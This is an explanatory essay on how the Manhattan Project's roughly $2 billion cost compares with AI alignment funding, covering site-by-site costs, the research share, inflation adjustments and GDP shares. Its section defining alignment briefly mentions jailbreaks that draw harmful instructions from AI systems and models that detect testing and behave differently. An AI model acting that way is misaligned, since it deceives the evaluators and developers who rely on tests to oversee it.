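# Comparing Manhattan Project spending with AI alignment funding

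## What are the two things being compared?

The Manhattan Project was the United States government's programme to build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army ran it from 1942, its bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and it cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. AI alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Companies, governments and philanthropies all fund it, and no single set of accounts covers all the spending.

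Writers on AI often use the cost of the Manhattan Project as a benchmark. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond called for a government programme modelled on the wartime one, whose cost he put at $24 billion, adjusted for inflation. He described that sum as "pocket change for the US government". The press uses the benchmark for AI as a whole. In 2026, TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* compared a Manhattan Project cost of roughly $36 billion, also adjusted for inflation, with the nearly $1.6 trillion that, according to Reuters, investors had put into AI since 2013. Hammond wanted to show that a rich country can afford a large project, while TechRadar wanted to show that the AI industry is now larger than famous past projects. Neither article gives a figure for alignment research, and they use different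 estimates of the Manhattan Project's cost.

### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Physicists soon worked out that each split released energy and more neutrons, which could split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Such a reaction could supply power if controlled, or cause an enormous explosion if not. In August 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote a letter of warning for Albert Einstein to sign, and President Roosevelt responded with a committee and a small amount of money. Fehner and Gosling (2012), in *The Manhattan Project*, a short history from the US Department of Energy, date the decision for a full-scale programme to 1942, after Pearl Harbor had brought the US into the war. The Army's Corps of Engineers ran the programme through a new office, the Manhattan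 Engineer District, which Leslie Groves took over that September. Fehner and Gosling liken the district to a large construction company working with extreme urgency. The Department of Energy's web history, also called *The Manhattan Project*, describes the scientists as playing a supporting role in the Army's construction enterprise.

Much of that construction was for making the explosive material, for which there were two candidates. One was uranium-235, a form of uranium that makes up only about 0.7% of the natural metal. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction that a bomb needs. The two forms are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them by their difference in mass, which is little more than 1%. The other candidate was plutonium, a newly discovered element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Nobody knew which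 material would be ready in time, so the project's leaders pursued both. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, workers enriched uranium by three methods in parallel. At Hanford in Washington State, the project built three large reactors and the plants to extract plutonium from their fuel. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, or nearly one American in a thousand, as the Federation of American Scientists points out.

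Enough material for the first bombs became available only in mid-1945. Scientists tested a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 14 August. The bombings had directly killed more than 200,000 people by the end of that year, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. The Army ran the factories for sixteen more months while politicians argued over military and civilian control. Groves's policy during this time was to "hold the line" by keeping the plants and their staff in good order and finishing the construction already under way, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Postscript*. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947.

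The project therefore had a commander, a customer and a date when someone else took over the bills. The end date for counting its costs is open to some argument. *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives $1.89 billion through December 1945. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. For most purposes, "about $2 billion" is close enough.

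### Alignment, safety and capability

Alignment research is less clearly defined than the Manhattan Project, and researchers do not fully agree on what "alignment" means. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, notes that the literature contains many definitions, some of them incompatible. A common definition is keeping an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intended. Scientists still largely do not understand whether today's systems have coherent goals or values, so in practice they work on behaviour, and the report's working definition is "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". One familiar failure is the "jailbreak", in which a user words a request to get harmful instructions from the system against its developer's wishes. A more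 worrying failure is a model that can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently then.

AI safety spending covers alignment research as well as evaluation, policy, security, biosecurity and the training of new researchers, and most published totals measure this wider category. Casper and Mindermann divide safety research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Their priorities in the last area include screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder for someone to build a biological weapon with an AI's help. A grant for screening counts as AI safety spending but not as alignment spending, because screening would not change the AI itself.

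Some researchers object even to classifying alignment as part of safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that a system can meet its designers' well-meant specification exactly and still cause harm, as other safety-critical machinery can. On this view, alignment means meeting requirements, and calling it safety asks too little of developers. This is a strong engineering point, but it matters little when counting funding, where the practical danger is that someone quotes a safety total as if all of it went to alignment.

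Capability research aims to make AI systems more powerful. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) separates it from alignment by the kind of evidence each has to produce. Capability researchers demonstrate what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what it cannot be made to do, even by people trying hard. Alignment researchers therefore learn more from the 0.1% of cases that failed a test than from the 99.9% score.

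That difference is clear in principle but hard to apply in a company's accounts. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one view on which an AI is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks that people give it. On that view, aligning a system means making it better at tasks, which capability researchers also do. In training from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers that people prefer. The resulting chatbot follows its developer's intentions more closely and is also a better product. A company could therefore defend counting all of the cost as alignment spending, or none of it.

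The phrase "AI Manhattan Project" is also used for both capability and safety work. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, use it for capability research, in the form of a government programme to train a model with about 500 times the computing of the largest one then in existence. They cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had urged Congress to fund a programme for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as able as people across most kinds of work. The online forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes dozens of leading scientists, with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, trying to build such a system safely before somebody else builds it carelessly. Hammond's proposal for the Foundation for American Innovation combines the two, since he wanted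 the government to train models more powerful than companies could justify, partly to study how they go wrong.

Nobody directs alignment research as Groves directed the Manhattan Project. Hammond counted both the major AI companies and small independent groups, such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, among its leading organisations. Governments also fund some of the work. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) mentions, for example, the £15 million Alignment Project at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the *Singapore Consensus*, and they came from companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. They agreed on a list of priorities but had no common budget to spend on it.

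Alignment also has no agreed end point. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Manhattan Project had one clear goal, a working bomb. The Trinity test in July 1945 showed that the harder of the two designs worked. Alignment researchers have no comparable test, partly because each more capable generation of models can fail in ways that earlier ones could not. Some doubt that the problem can be solved at all, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) states this view in its title. Alignment spending can therefore be measured per year, but any "total cost of alignment" is a forecast.

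### Totals, yearly rates and shares of output

Comparing the full cost of the Manhattan Project with one year of alignment funding sets the total for a finished project against a single year of ongoing spending. Suppose a town builds a bridge for $50 million over five years, while a clinic spends $5 million a year on medical research and has no plans to stop. The bridge cost ten times the clinic's yearly research budget, but the town spent only twice as much per year, $10 million against $5 million. After ten years, the clinic will have spent as much as the whole bridge cost.

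The ranking of real programmes can change in the same way. The Congressional Research Service compared spending on the Manhattan Project, the Apollo moon landings and federal energy technology research, all in 2008 dollars.

| Programme | Fiscal years | Total | Average per year | Share of US GDP in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | 5 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 0.4% |
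| Apollo, 1960–1973 | 14 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 0.4% |
| Energy technology research, 1974–2008 | 35 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.1% |

Energy research has the largest total cost but the smallest yearly average. Apollo cost more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project, but at their peaks both programmes took the same share of the national economy.

GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year. A GDP share is spending divided by GDP over the same period, and the peak-year share is the share in the most expensive year. For a programme like the Manhattan Project, on which spending rose and fell steeply, the peak-year share can be well above the average share. The Congressional Research Service gives the project's peak year as 1946, while Brookings gives it as 1944.

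Mixing total spending with a one-year measure leads to mistakes. Berg and Ho apply the peak-year share of 0.4% to today's US GDP and get about $122 billion. That is what the country would spend in one year if it matched the wartime peak, but a reader could easily take it for the price of the whole project. The blog post *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* describes the $2 billion total as almost 1% of GDP at the time. This divides several years of spending by one year of GDP, and the result is more than double the peak-year share.

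Geography can also distort the ratio. The usual Manhattan Project total is what the American government spent, and the 0.4% is a share of American GDP, but alignment funding comes from several countries. Dividing the world's alignment spending by American GDP would make the effort look larger than it is, while counting only American money would leave out funders such as the British government.

Spending can also be given in nominal or adjusted dollars. Nominal dollars are the sums paid at the time, which for the Manhattan Project come to about $2 billion. Adjusted dollars restate those sums in the money of a later year, usually with a price index, which tracks how consumer prices, wages or some other set of costs have risen. A writer has to choose the index and the year, and "today" in an old article may mean a year decades ago.

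Published figures for the bomb in "today's dollars" run from about $20 billion to well over $100 billion. Brookings is at the bottom of the range, with $20 billion in 1996 dollars for spending through August 1945. The historian Alex Wellerstein reached about $30 billion in 2012 dollars (*The price of the Manhattan Project*, 2013). The semiconductor analyst G. Dan Hutcheson converted the original $2 billion in two ways, getting $31.6 billion by consumer prices and $281 billion by share of GDP (*From the Front Lines*, 2010).

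## What did the Manhattan Project's money pay for?

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories for making uranium-235 and plutonium. The standard breakdown comes from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, who gave the cost of each site in an appendix to the first volume of the *History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Brookings and Wellerstein reproduce these figures, which cover 1942 to the end of 1945 and add up to $1,889,604,000.

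Hewlett was the Commission's chief historian and had access to its classified files. The President and the Bomb, a website on nuclear history, still describes his volumes as a "first draft" because Commission officials could change what he wrote. That probably matters less for a table of costs than for an account of who decided what. A bigger limitation, as Brookings points out, is that nobody seems to know what each facility cost in each year.

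| Site or item | Cost through 1945 ($ million) | Share of total | Plant as share of the item's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oak Ridge, total** | 1,188.4 | 63% | 74% |
| K-25 gaseous diffusion plant | 512.2 | 27% | 89% |
| Y-12 electromagnetic plant | 477.6 | 25% | 63% |
| Headquarters and central utilities | 156.0 | 8% | 65% |
| Clinton Laboratories | 26.9 | 1% | 44% |
| S-50 thermal diffusion plant | 15.7 | 1% | 68% |
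| **Hanford** | 390.1 | 21% | 87% |
| **Special operating materials** | 103.4 | 5% | 20% |
| **Los Alamos** | 74.1 | 4% | 50% |
| **Research and development** | 69.7 | 4% | 91% |
| **Government overhead** | 37.3 | 2% | 61% |
| **Heavy water plants** | 26.8 | 1% | 59% |
| **Total** | 1,889.6 | 100% | 73% |

### What each site did

Two uranium enrichment plants, K-25 and Y-12, took more than half of the budget. At K-25, workers pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 passed through slightly more easily, but each barrier made so little difference that the gas had to go through thousands of stages. K-25 cost nearly a third more than the entire Hanford plutonium site. At Y-12, large magnets bent beams of electrically charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms followed a tighter curve into separate collectors. S-50, a much smaller plant, used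 the tendency of the lighter form to drift towards a hot surface. The three plants were in a part of Tennessee that also held the project's headquarters, its central utilities and Clinton Laboratories, where engineers tested plutonium production with a pilot reactor and a chemical separation plant before Hanford made plutonium at full scale.

"Special operating materials" were raw materials for the project as a whole. Most of the money spent on them bought uranium, according to Wellerstein, and some bought fluorine and highly refined graphite. The Hanford reactors needed graphite as a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium-235. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, is also a moderator. The project paid for heavy water plants at Trail in British Columbia and at three sites in the United States in case graphite turned out to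 be a poor moderator. The graphite worked, and nobody used the heavy water on a large scale during the war.

Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy in November 1945 that Los Alamos, besides designing the bombs, did some of the final processing of the uranium and plutonium, assembled the bombs and supplied the technical team that went overseas with them.

The "research and development" line has no list of recipients. It presumably covers much of the university work, such as that of the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago. A volume of the Manhattan District's official history (1946) describes research and development under that laboratory from January 1942 to the end of 1946.

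### Plant and operations

Hewlett and Anderson divided the total into $1,382 million for "plant" (73%) and $508 million for "operations" (27%) without defining either term. Wellerstein's best guess is that plant means start-up and one-off costs, such as construction and big purchases of materials, while operations means day-to-day costs, such as labour and electricity. This fits K-25 and Hanford, where nearly nine-tenths of the spending was on plant, but it fits spending on materials less well, since 80% of the money for uranium, graphite and fluorine was counted as operations.

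The strangest line is research and development, which is 91% plant, leaving only $6.4 million for operations. If plant meant buildings and equipment, the laboratories on this line would have cost ten times as much to set up as to run for several years of war. That is hard to believe, particularly of universities that already had buildings.

Figures that Groves gave the Senate committee suggest an explanation. He reported that the project had spent or committed $1,595 million of capital on plants and facilities by 30 June 1945, including $186 million for research. The Army seems to have counted research as part of the cost of getting its factories, so the 73% covers more than construction. Removing the plant portion of the research and development line lowers the figure to about 70%, and other lines may contain similar items.

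The split also affects how to estimate the cost per bomb. Brookings divides the project's spending by the four devices it produced, one of which was never used. Using spending through the end of 1945, that comes to about $470 million each in wartime dollars. But most of the money had gone into factories that could keep producing, so a fifth bomb would have cost far less than that average. How much less is unclear. When a reader asked about this, Wellerstein replied that nobody really kept track of that kind of information.

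### How much of it was research?

Los Alamos accounts for 4% of the total, and writers sometimes treat this as the scientific share. A more generous figure adds the research and development line and Clinton Laboratories:

$74.1 million + $69.7 million + $26.9 million = $170.7 million

This is 9% of the total. Groves's figure of $186 million for research is also about 9% of his total of roughly $2 billion for the project. His breakdown does not show which laboratories he counted, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

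The 9% includes much that was not research. Half of the spending at Los Alamos went to plant, and Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy that it resembled an ordinary military reservation, with housing for married people and separate quarters for everyone else. Clinton Laboratories had to build a working reactor. Counting only the operations money for the three items, on the assumption that it paid for the scientists and their running costs, reduces the total to $58 million, or 3%. That figure is almost certainly too low because of how the accounts treat university research.

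The 9% may also leave out research that the project paid for through its production plants. The electromagnetic process needed so much research that the official history has a volume on it, separate from those on design, construction and operation (Manhattan District, 1947). Groves's memoir, as quoted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025), puts the cost of research for Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, at $20 million up to the end of 1946, compared with $304 million for construction, $204 million for operation and $6 million for engineering. Some or all of the $20 million may already be included in the $171 million for research and development, but even adding all of it would only raise the share to about 10%.

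Industrial development is harder to count. Groves told the senators that DuPont, which built Hanford, had over 10,000 subcontractors there, most of them supplying assembled parts rather than raw materials. He thought at least half of these items needed special know-how, some of which took American industry more than 18 months to acquire. At Y-12, individual elements of the process worked before the whole process did, and managers and advisers spent many months on the problem. A company today might well record some of this effort as research and development. The wartime accounts give no way to separate it from the cost of building and running the plants, so the true share of spending that went to research and development, broadly defined, could be well above 10%.

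Time reported that Oppenheimer told senators the wartime work "was not science" but a "frantic and rather ruthless exploitation of the known". He was contrasting it with the slower work of finding out new things, which he wanted physicists to get back to. By this narrow definition of science, even Los Alamos did little of it, although it did a lot of difficult technical work.

### Why production cost so much

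Early planners expected the project to cost far less than it did. In December 1941 Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, estimated that the next stage of work, from fundamental physics to pilot plants, would cost four or five million dollars. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, records that Bush wanted the Army to take over once full-scale construction began. The research items in the later accounts totaled more than thirty times Bush's estimate, but were still much smaller than spending on the factories.

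A year later, the committee overseeing the project told Roosevelt it would cost about $400 million. By the end of 1945 it had cost nearly five times as much. Estimates for Y-12 rose especially quickly. According to the memoir passage in Isegoria, the first construction estimate was $12 million to $17 million, and the next was $35 million. Groves explained that both estimates were for a much smaller plant than the one he finally built.

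Part of the expense came from having to process a great deal of uranium to get a little uranium-235. The rest came from the decision to build several kinds of plant at full scale at once, because testing the methods one after another could have taken longer than the war. The three enrichment plants cost about $1,005 million, or 53% of all spending, and adding Hanford brings the share to 74%.

By November 1945, Groves had stopped some of the work at Oak Ridge to economise, "remembering that money is now controlling where time was before", as he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy. He guessed that making a bomb again from nothing, but with everything the project had learned, would take two years instead of nearly three.

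Pilot plants were only a limited guide to building at full scale. When a senator asked whether the pilot model at Clinton had shown engineers how to build Hanford, Groves compared it to having the headline of a three-column newspaper story. The full-scale plants also needed housing for their workers. Groves's breakdown of capital spending lists $162.5 million for housing, not much less than the $186 million for research. Running the plants became the main task from early 1944, according to Restricted Data (2013), Wellerstein's blog on nuclear history.

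Production also determined when the first bomb was ready. Groves testified that the date depended entirely on when there was enough material. More than two years earlier, he had told Los Alamos to be ready to test a bomb as soon as possible after the material arrived, and he recalled that the laboratory was about three days late. If the factories had been ready a year sooner, the scientists might have caused the delay instead.

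Wellerstein concludes from the cost table that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. He estimates that about 80% of the money went to producing the explosive material, yet popular accounts focus mostly on Los Alamos. He suggests this is partly because people saw the bomb as the ultimate product of modern science, and because stories about brilliant physicists are more entertaining than stories about factories. He also suggests that secrecy contributed, since the government could publish much of the basic science, which physicists around the world already knew, but kept the factories' chemistry, metallurgy and engineering secret.

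Wellerstein supports this reading with Oppenheimer's 1945 testimony to Congress. Oppenheimer said he deplored the tendency of scientists, himself included, to pretend they had done the job with their own hands. He said there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein applies the same point to Germany, whose physicists were behind but not hopelessly so. He thinks it mattered more that Germany never came close to turning laboratory knowledge into an industrial programme.

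The table is good evidence for Wellerstein's view of where the effort went. It is weaker evidence of how much each part mattered, because a cheap item can be essential. Los Alamos took 4% of the money, but without it the other 96% would have produced fissile material and no bomb.

### What the total leaves out

The project paid $1.89 billion, but the bomb cost the United States and its allies more than that. Some of the costs missing from this figure are small, and others have no reliable estimate.

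The Army Air Forces paid for the bombers. Its Silverplate programme modified 46 B-29s, trained the crews and supported the base on the Pacific island of Tinian. Brookings excludes this work from the project's cost and puts it at $76 million in 1996 dollars, which is a little under $7 million in wartime money if its conversion is reversed. Brookings's description does not mention buying the aircraft. At about $640,000 each, a price Wellerstein quotes, 46 of them would come to another $29 million. Both sums together would add about 2% to the project's total.

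The magnets at Y-12 needed huge amounts of metal to carry electricity. Copper was the normal choice, but the war had made it scarce, so the project borrowed silver from the US Treasury. Groves's construction figure of $304 million, quoted by Isegoria, excludes the value of this silver. Counting the silver's full price would overstate the cost, since the metal was on loan, but a programme that couldn't borrow it would have had to buy silver or find copper.

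The government rationed scarce materials during the war through priority ratings, and Groves secured a very high one, AA-1, in July 1944. The pace of the work depended "to a great extent" on priorities, according to the Manhattan District's 1947 history of the priorities programme, which also describes efforts to avoid disrupting other war work. The project's accounts include what it paid for steel, but not any delay to a shipyard that had to wait for steel as a result. Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy that the President had to decide to put the effort into this project rather than something else. The effect on other work may be the largest omission from the accounts, and nobody can reliably put a price on it.

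**British work.** Britain's atomic programme, code-named Tube Alloys, was larger and more advanced than the American one in 1940 and 1941. The American accounts do not include its costs. British scientists later joined the project in the United States, including 19 who went to Los Alamos. Groves called their direct contribution "helpful but not vital", though he thought there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima without Britain's early push.

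The government took the sites by compulsory purchase, paying about $2.6 million at Oak Ridge, or around $47 an acre. The National Park Service says the project displaced tribes, farmers and homesteaders, some of whom had only 30 days to leave and received minimal compensation. At Hanford, workers put radioactive waste into temporary underground tanks that later leaked, and the government is still paying for the clean-up, long after the project's accounts closed.

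**Spending before and after.** The table starts in 1942, so it omits the first American research on fission, which cost little by comparison. An essay published by the Veterans Breakfast Club argues that including this research hides a distinct change in late 1942, from investigation to an effort to produce a weapon.

The later cut-off makes more difference. The total had reached $2.191 billion by the time the Atomic Energy Commission took over, about $300 million, or 16%, more than the total in the table. This is in line with the Congressional Research Service's figure. Groves had already told the senators in November 1945 that the cost was a little over $2 billion, perhaps $2.1 billion, which is higher than Hewlett and Anderson's figure for the end of that year. He admitted he did not know the exact sum, and he may have been including money the Army had committed but not yet paid.

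## What would the Manhattan Project cost today?

The Manhattan Project's original cost of $1.89 billion is equivalent to about $26 billion, $35 billion, $55 billion or $256 billion today, depending on how it is adjusted. The figures differ because prices, wages and the size of the economy have grown at very different rates since the 1940s, and each is appropriate for a different comparison.

Williamson and Cain's *Defining Measures of Worth* argues that a sum of money has worth only relative to something else, such as the goods it could buy or the hours someone must work to earn it. In one example, an accountant earned $2,250 in 1931. Adjusted for consumer prices, that salary comes to $40,000 in 2021, when the median accountant earned $77,250. The $40,000 figure roughly reflects what the old salary could buy, but it understates where the accountant ranked among other earners, because pay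 in general has risen faster than prices.

The spread between measures is wider for large projects. Officer and Williamson, in *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, convert the cost of the Empire State Building, $41 million in 1931, into 2011 dollars. They get $507 million with the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the economy produces, and $606 million with consumer prices. Production workers' pay gives $2.15 billion, and share of GDP gives about $8.1 billion, 16 times the lowest figure. For projects like this, MeasuringWorth's *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth* recommends the deflator or a wage index for estimating what the materials and labour would cost now, and GDP share for judging how important the project was to the country, since fewer materials and workers were available in the past.

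### Four conversions of the same sum

Prices rose over the several years of the Manhattan Project, so a strict conversion would adjust each year's spending separately. A simpler method, which Brookings uses, treats all the spending as 1944 money because spending was heaviest that year.

The official US consumer price index averaged 17.6 in 1944 and about 322 in 2025, so consumer prices rose about 18.3 times:

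$1.89 billion × 18.3 = $35 billion

The GDP deflator also covers machinery, construction and government services. It rose by a little under 14 times, which gives $26 billion. Officer and Williamson prefer the deflator to consumer prices for government projects, and it suits this one because consumer price indexes do not cover goods such as reactors.

Production workers in manufacturing earned around $1 an hour in 1944 and around $29 in 2025. Scaling the project's cost by that increase gives $55 billion. This is higher than either price-based figure because an hour's pay buys more goods now than it did in 1944.

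US GDP was about $225 billion in 1944. Berg and Ho's calculation for Epoch AI implies that it had reached about $30.5 trillion by mid-2025, or 136 times as much. At the same share of GDP, the Manhattan Project would therefore cost $256 billion. Every further trillion dollars of GDP adds about $8 billion to that figure.

| Measure | Increase, 1944–2025 | $1.89 billion becomes | Question it answers |
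|---|---|---|---|
| GDP deflator | 14 times | $26 billion | How much could the money buy across the whole economy? |
| Consumer prices | 18 times | $35 billion | How much could it buy in the shops? |
| Production workers' pay | 29 times | $55 billion | How many hours of factory work could it pay for? |
| GDP | 136 times | $256 billion | How much of the country's output did it take? |

The difference between $26 billion and $256 billion comes from economic growth. The US population is about 2.5 times what it was in 1944, and output per person, adjusted for inflation, is about four times as large. The country therefore produces roughly ten times as much, so the same share of its output is worth roughly ten times as much. In 1944 the project's total cost was about $14 per American. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $190, but the same share of today's output per person is about $750.

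The choice of starting year affects the GDP-based figure much more than the price-based one. Treating all the money as 1942 dollars raises the consumer-price figure only from $35 billion to $37 billion, but it raises the GDP figure to nearly $350 billion, because American output grew by more than a third between 1942 and 1944. A similar choice probably explains Hutcheson's $281 billion, the highest published figure. It fits a calculation that divides $2 billion by the GDP of 1940, about $100 billion, when the US was not yet at war and had barely begun to study fission. Using the GDP of 1944 would have given him less than half as much.

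The end date for the accounts has a smaller effect. Using the $2.2 billion total, which runs to the end of 1946, raises all four figures by 16%, to about $30 billion with the deflator and almost $300 billion with GDP.

### Three shares of GDP

Writers often state the project's cost as a percentage of GDP without making clear which percentage they mean. Official figures put US GDP at about $166 billion in 1942, $203 billion in 1943, $225 billion in 1944 and $228 billion in 1945, or $822 billion for the four years. These support three quite different shares:

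| Share | Calculation | Result | Equivalent with GDP of $30.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cost over one year's GDP | $1.89 billion ÷ $225 billion | 0.84% | $256 billion in total |
| Average over 1942–1945 | $1.89 billion ÷ $822 billion | 0.23% | $70 billion a year for four years |
| Peak year, 1944 | $0.92 billion ÷ $225 billion | 0.41% | $125 billion for one year |

Four years at $70 billion come to $280 billion rather than $256 billion because the average includes 1942 and 1943, when the economy was smaller.

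Calculating the peak-year share of GDP requires a figure for spending in 1944 alone. In his essay for the Veterans Breakfast Club, Wellerstein writes that the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day on the project that year. Over 366 days that comes to $915 million, which is 0.41% of GDP and nearly half of the project's total through 1945. F. G. Gosling, in *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*, puts spending at $100 million a month by mid-1944. A full year at that pace would have taken 0.53% of GDP, so 0.41% for the whole year is plausible if spending was lower in other months.

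This also agrees with the peak of 0.4% of GDP given by the Congressional Research Service, although that report dates the peak to 1946. The 0.4% looks sound, but the date is probably a mistake, because the report also puts peak spending at 1% of federal outlays. The government spent about $55 billion in fiscal 1946, which ran from July 1945 to June 1946, and 1% of that was only about 0.25% of GDP. In fiscal 1944 and 1945 it spent more than $90 billion a year, and 1% of that was about 0.4% of GDP. The project's running total also grew by only about $300 million in calendar year 1946.

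Peak spending is easy to mistake for a typical year's spending. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, says the Manhattan and Apollo programmes took about 0.4% of GDP "annually", which it equates with $100 billion today. Four years at that rate would have cost 1.6% of one year's GDP, nearly twice what the Manhattan Project cost.

### Where the published figures come from

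Most published figures fall between $20 billion and $36 billion, but they are not directly comparable because they are in dollars of different years and writers used different indices to calculate them.

| Source | Figure | Dollars of | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | $21.6 billion | 1996 | $1.89 billion × 11.4, with 1944 as the base year |
| Congressional Research Service | $22 billion | 2008 | $2.2 billion × 10, from the GDP deflator |
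| Wellerstein | $30 billion | 2012 | $1.89 billion × 15.9, from production workers' pay |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $24 billion | 2023 | Not stated |
| Berg and Ho | $122 billion a year | 2025 | 0.4% of GDP |

The $21.6 billion figure from Brookings is in 1996 dollars, so it leaves out about thirty years of inflation. Brookings also converted the wartime spending to 1996 dollars with a higher multiplier than general inflation would give. Consumer prices rose about ninefold between 1944 and 1996, and the GDP deflator rose less. Brookings states the base year but not the index, which may have been one for military or government costs. Updating the $21.6 billion to 2025 with consumer prices therefore gives $44 billion, compared with $35 billion for a direct conversion from 1944.

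Wellerstein chose a production-labour index because most of the work was construction, but different records of pay give different totals. Average hourly pay in manufacturing rose nearly 19-fold between 1945 and 2012, more than his multiplier of 15.9, and using it would have raised his total to about $35 billion. His Veterans Breakfast Club essay gives a range of around $30 billion to $50 billion, depending on the conversion. The deflator figure of $26 billion and the pay figure of $55 billion both fall just outside that range.

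Hammond didn't explain how he calculated his $24 billion figure in the Foundation for American Innovation article, but it fits the GDP deflator, which converts $1.89 billion to $24 billion or $25 billion in 2023 dollars. Adjusting for consumer prices would have given about $33 billion. TechRadar's figure of $36 billion, published three years later, is close to the consumer-price result. It is 50% higher than Hammond's, and most of the difference probably comes from the choice of index. Hammond's figure is the better guide to what a government's purchases would cost.

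The estimates of $100 billion or more are based on the project's share of GDP. Berg and Ho's $122 billion is for one year at the wartime peak. Scott Alexander's blog post on "biological anchors", a method of forecasting advanced AI by comparing computers with brains, gives $100 billion, based on a share of 0.5%. That implies GDP of $20 trillion, and 0.5% of GDP would now be about $150 billion. The 0.5% also doesn't match any of the three shares. It is higher than the share for the peak year and lower than the project's whole cost divided by one year's GDP. The $100 billion figure is reasonable as a round number for one very expensive year, but too low as a total for the project.

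### The bomb as a share of the war

In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Stan Norris cited a Pentagon fact sheet that put the total cost of the war to the United States at $288 billion. The Manhattan Project's $1.89 billion is 0.66% of that. Wellerstein, using the rounder figure of $2 billion, replied that the bomb accounted for $7 of every $1,000 the country spent on the war, which he still found impressive for a single project.

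In 1996 dollars, Brookings puts the project at $21.6 billion and the war at about $3.3 trillion, which gives almost the same share, 0.65%. This is probably not independent confirmation, because $288 billion multiplied by 11.4 is also $3.3 trillion.

Several ordinary weapons cost more than the bomb. In 1996 dollars, Brookings estimates spending of $64 billion on tanks and $24 billion on small arms, excluding ammunition, compared with $20 billion on the bomb through August 1945. Its figure for heavy field artillery is $4 billion. According to the Veterans Breakfast Club essay, the most expensive weapons programme was the B-29 bomber, at about $3 billion in wartime dollars.

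The bomb's share looks small because the war was so expensive. The $288 billion was about a third of everything the country produced from 1942 to 1945. At its peak, the Apollo programme took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, but 2.2% of federal spending compared with the Manhattan Project's 1%, according to the Congressional Research Service. The shares of federal spending differ because wartime budgets were much larger relative to the economy.

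For the same reason, the project's share of war spending does not give a useful modern price. Taking 0.66% of a peacetime defence budget of $1 trillion would give $6.6 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $70 billion that matches the project's average share of GDP. The percentage is useful for judging how the government divided its war spending between the bomb and everything else.

### Why none of these is the price of a repeat

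Adjusting the Manhattan Project's budget for inflation gives its cost in today's money, but a country starting a bomb programme now would buy different things. The project tried enriching uranium in centrifuges, which spin it as a gas, but had largely given up on them by 1944. German and Austrian scientists working in the Soviet Union perfected the method after the war. A modern programme would therefore have little reason to copy K-25 and Y-12, the enrichment plants that took more than half of the original budget. It might spend more in other areas. The Congressional Research Service notes that the project's leaders had little concern for the environmental impact of their work. A government today would probably have to pay for much safer waste handling.

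Some of what the project made had no market price. A reader of Wellerstein's article pointed out that all the world's central bank reserves could not have bought a gram of plutonium in 1941. A price index can adjust what the project spent on wages and steel to make plutonium, but it cannot show what a buyer would have paid for the plutonium itself.

Even the prices of ordinary goods are an imperfect guide, because the wartime government controlled many prices and rationed scarce materials, so a ton of steel could have a modest official price and still be very hard to get. According to one estimate in the Veterans Breakfast Club essay, the project used more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel in 1943, much more than its share of war spending would suggest.

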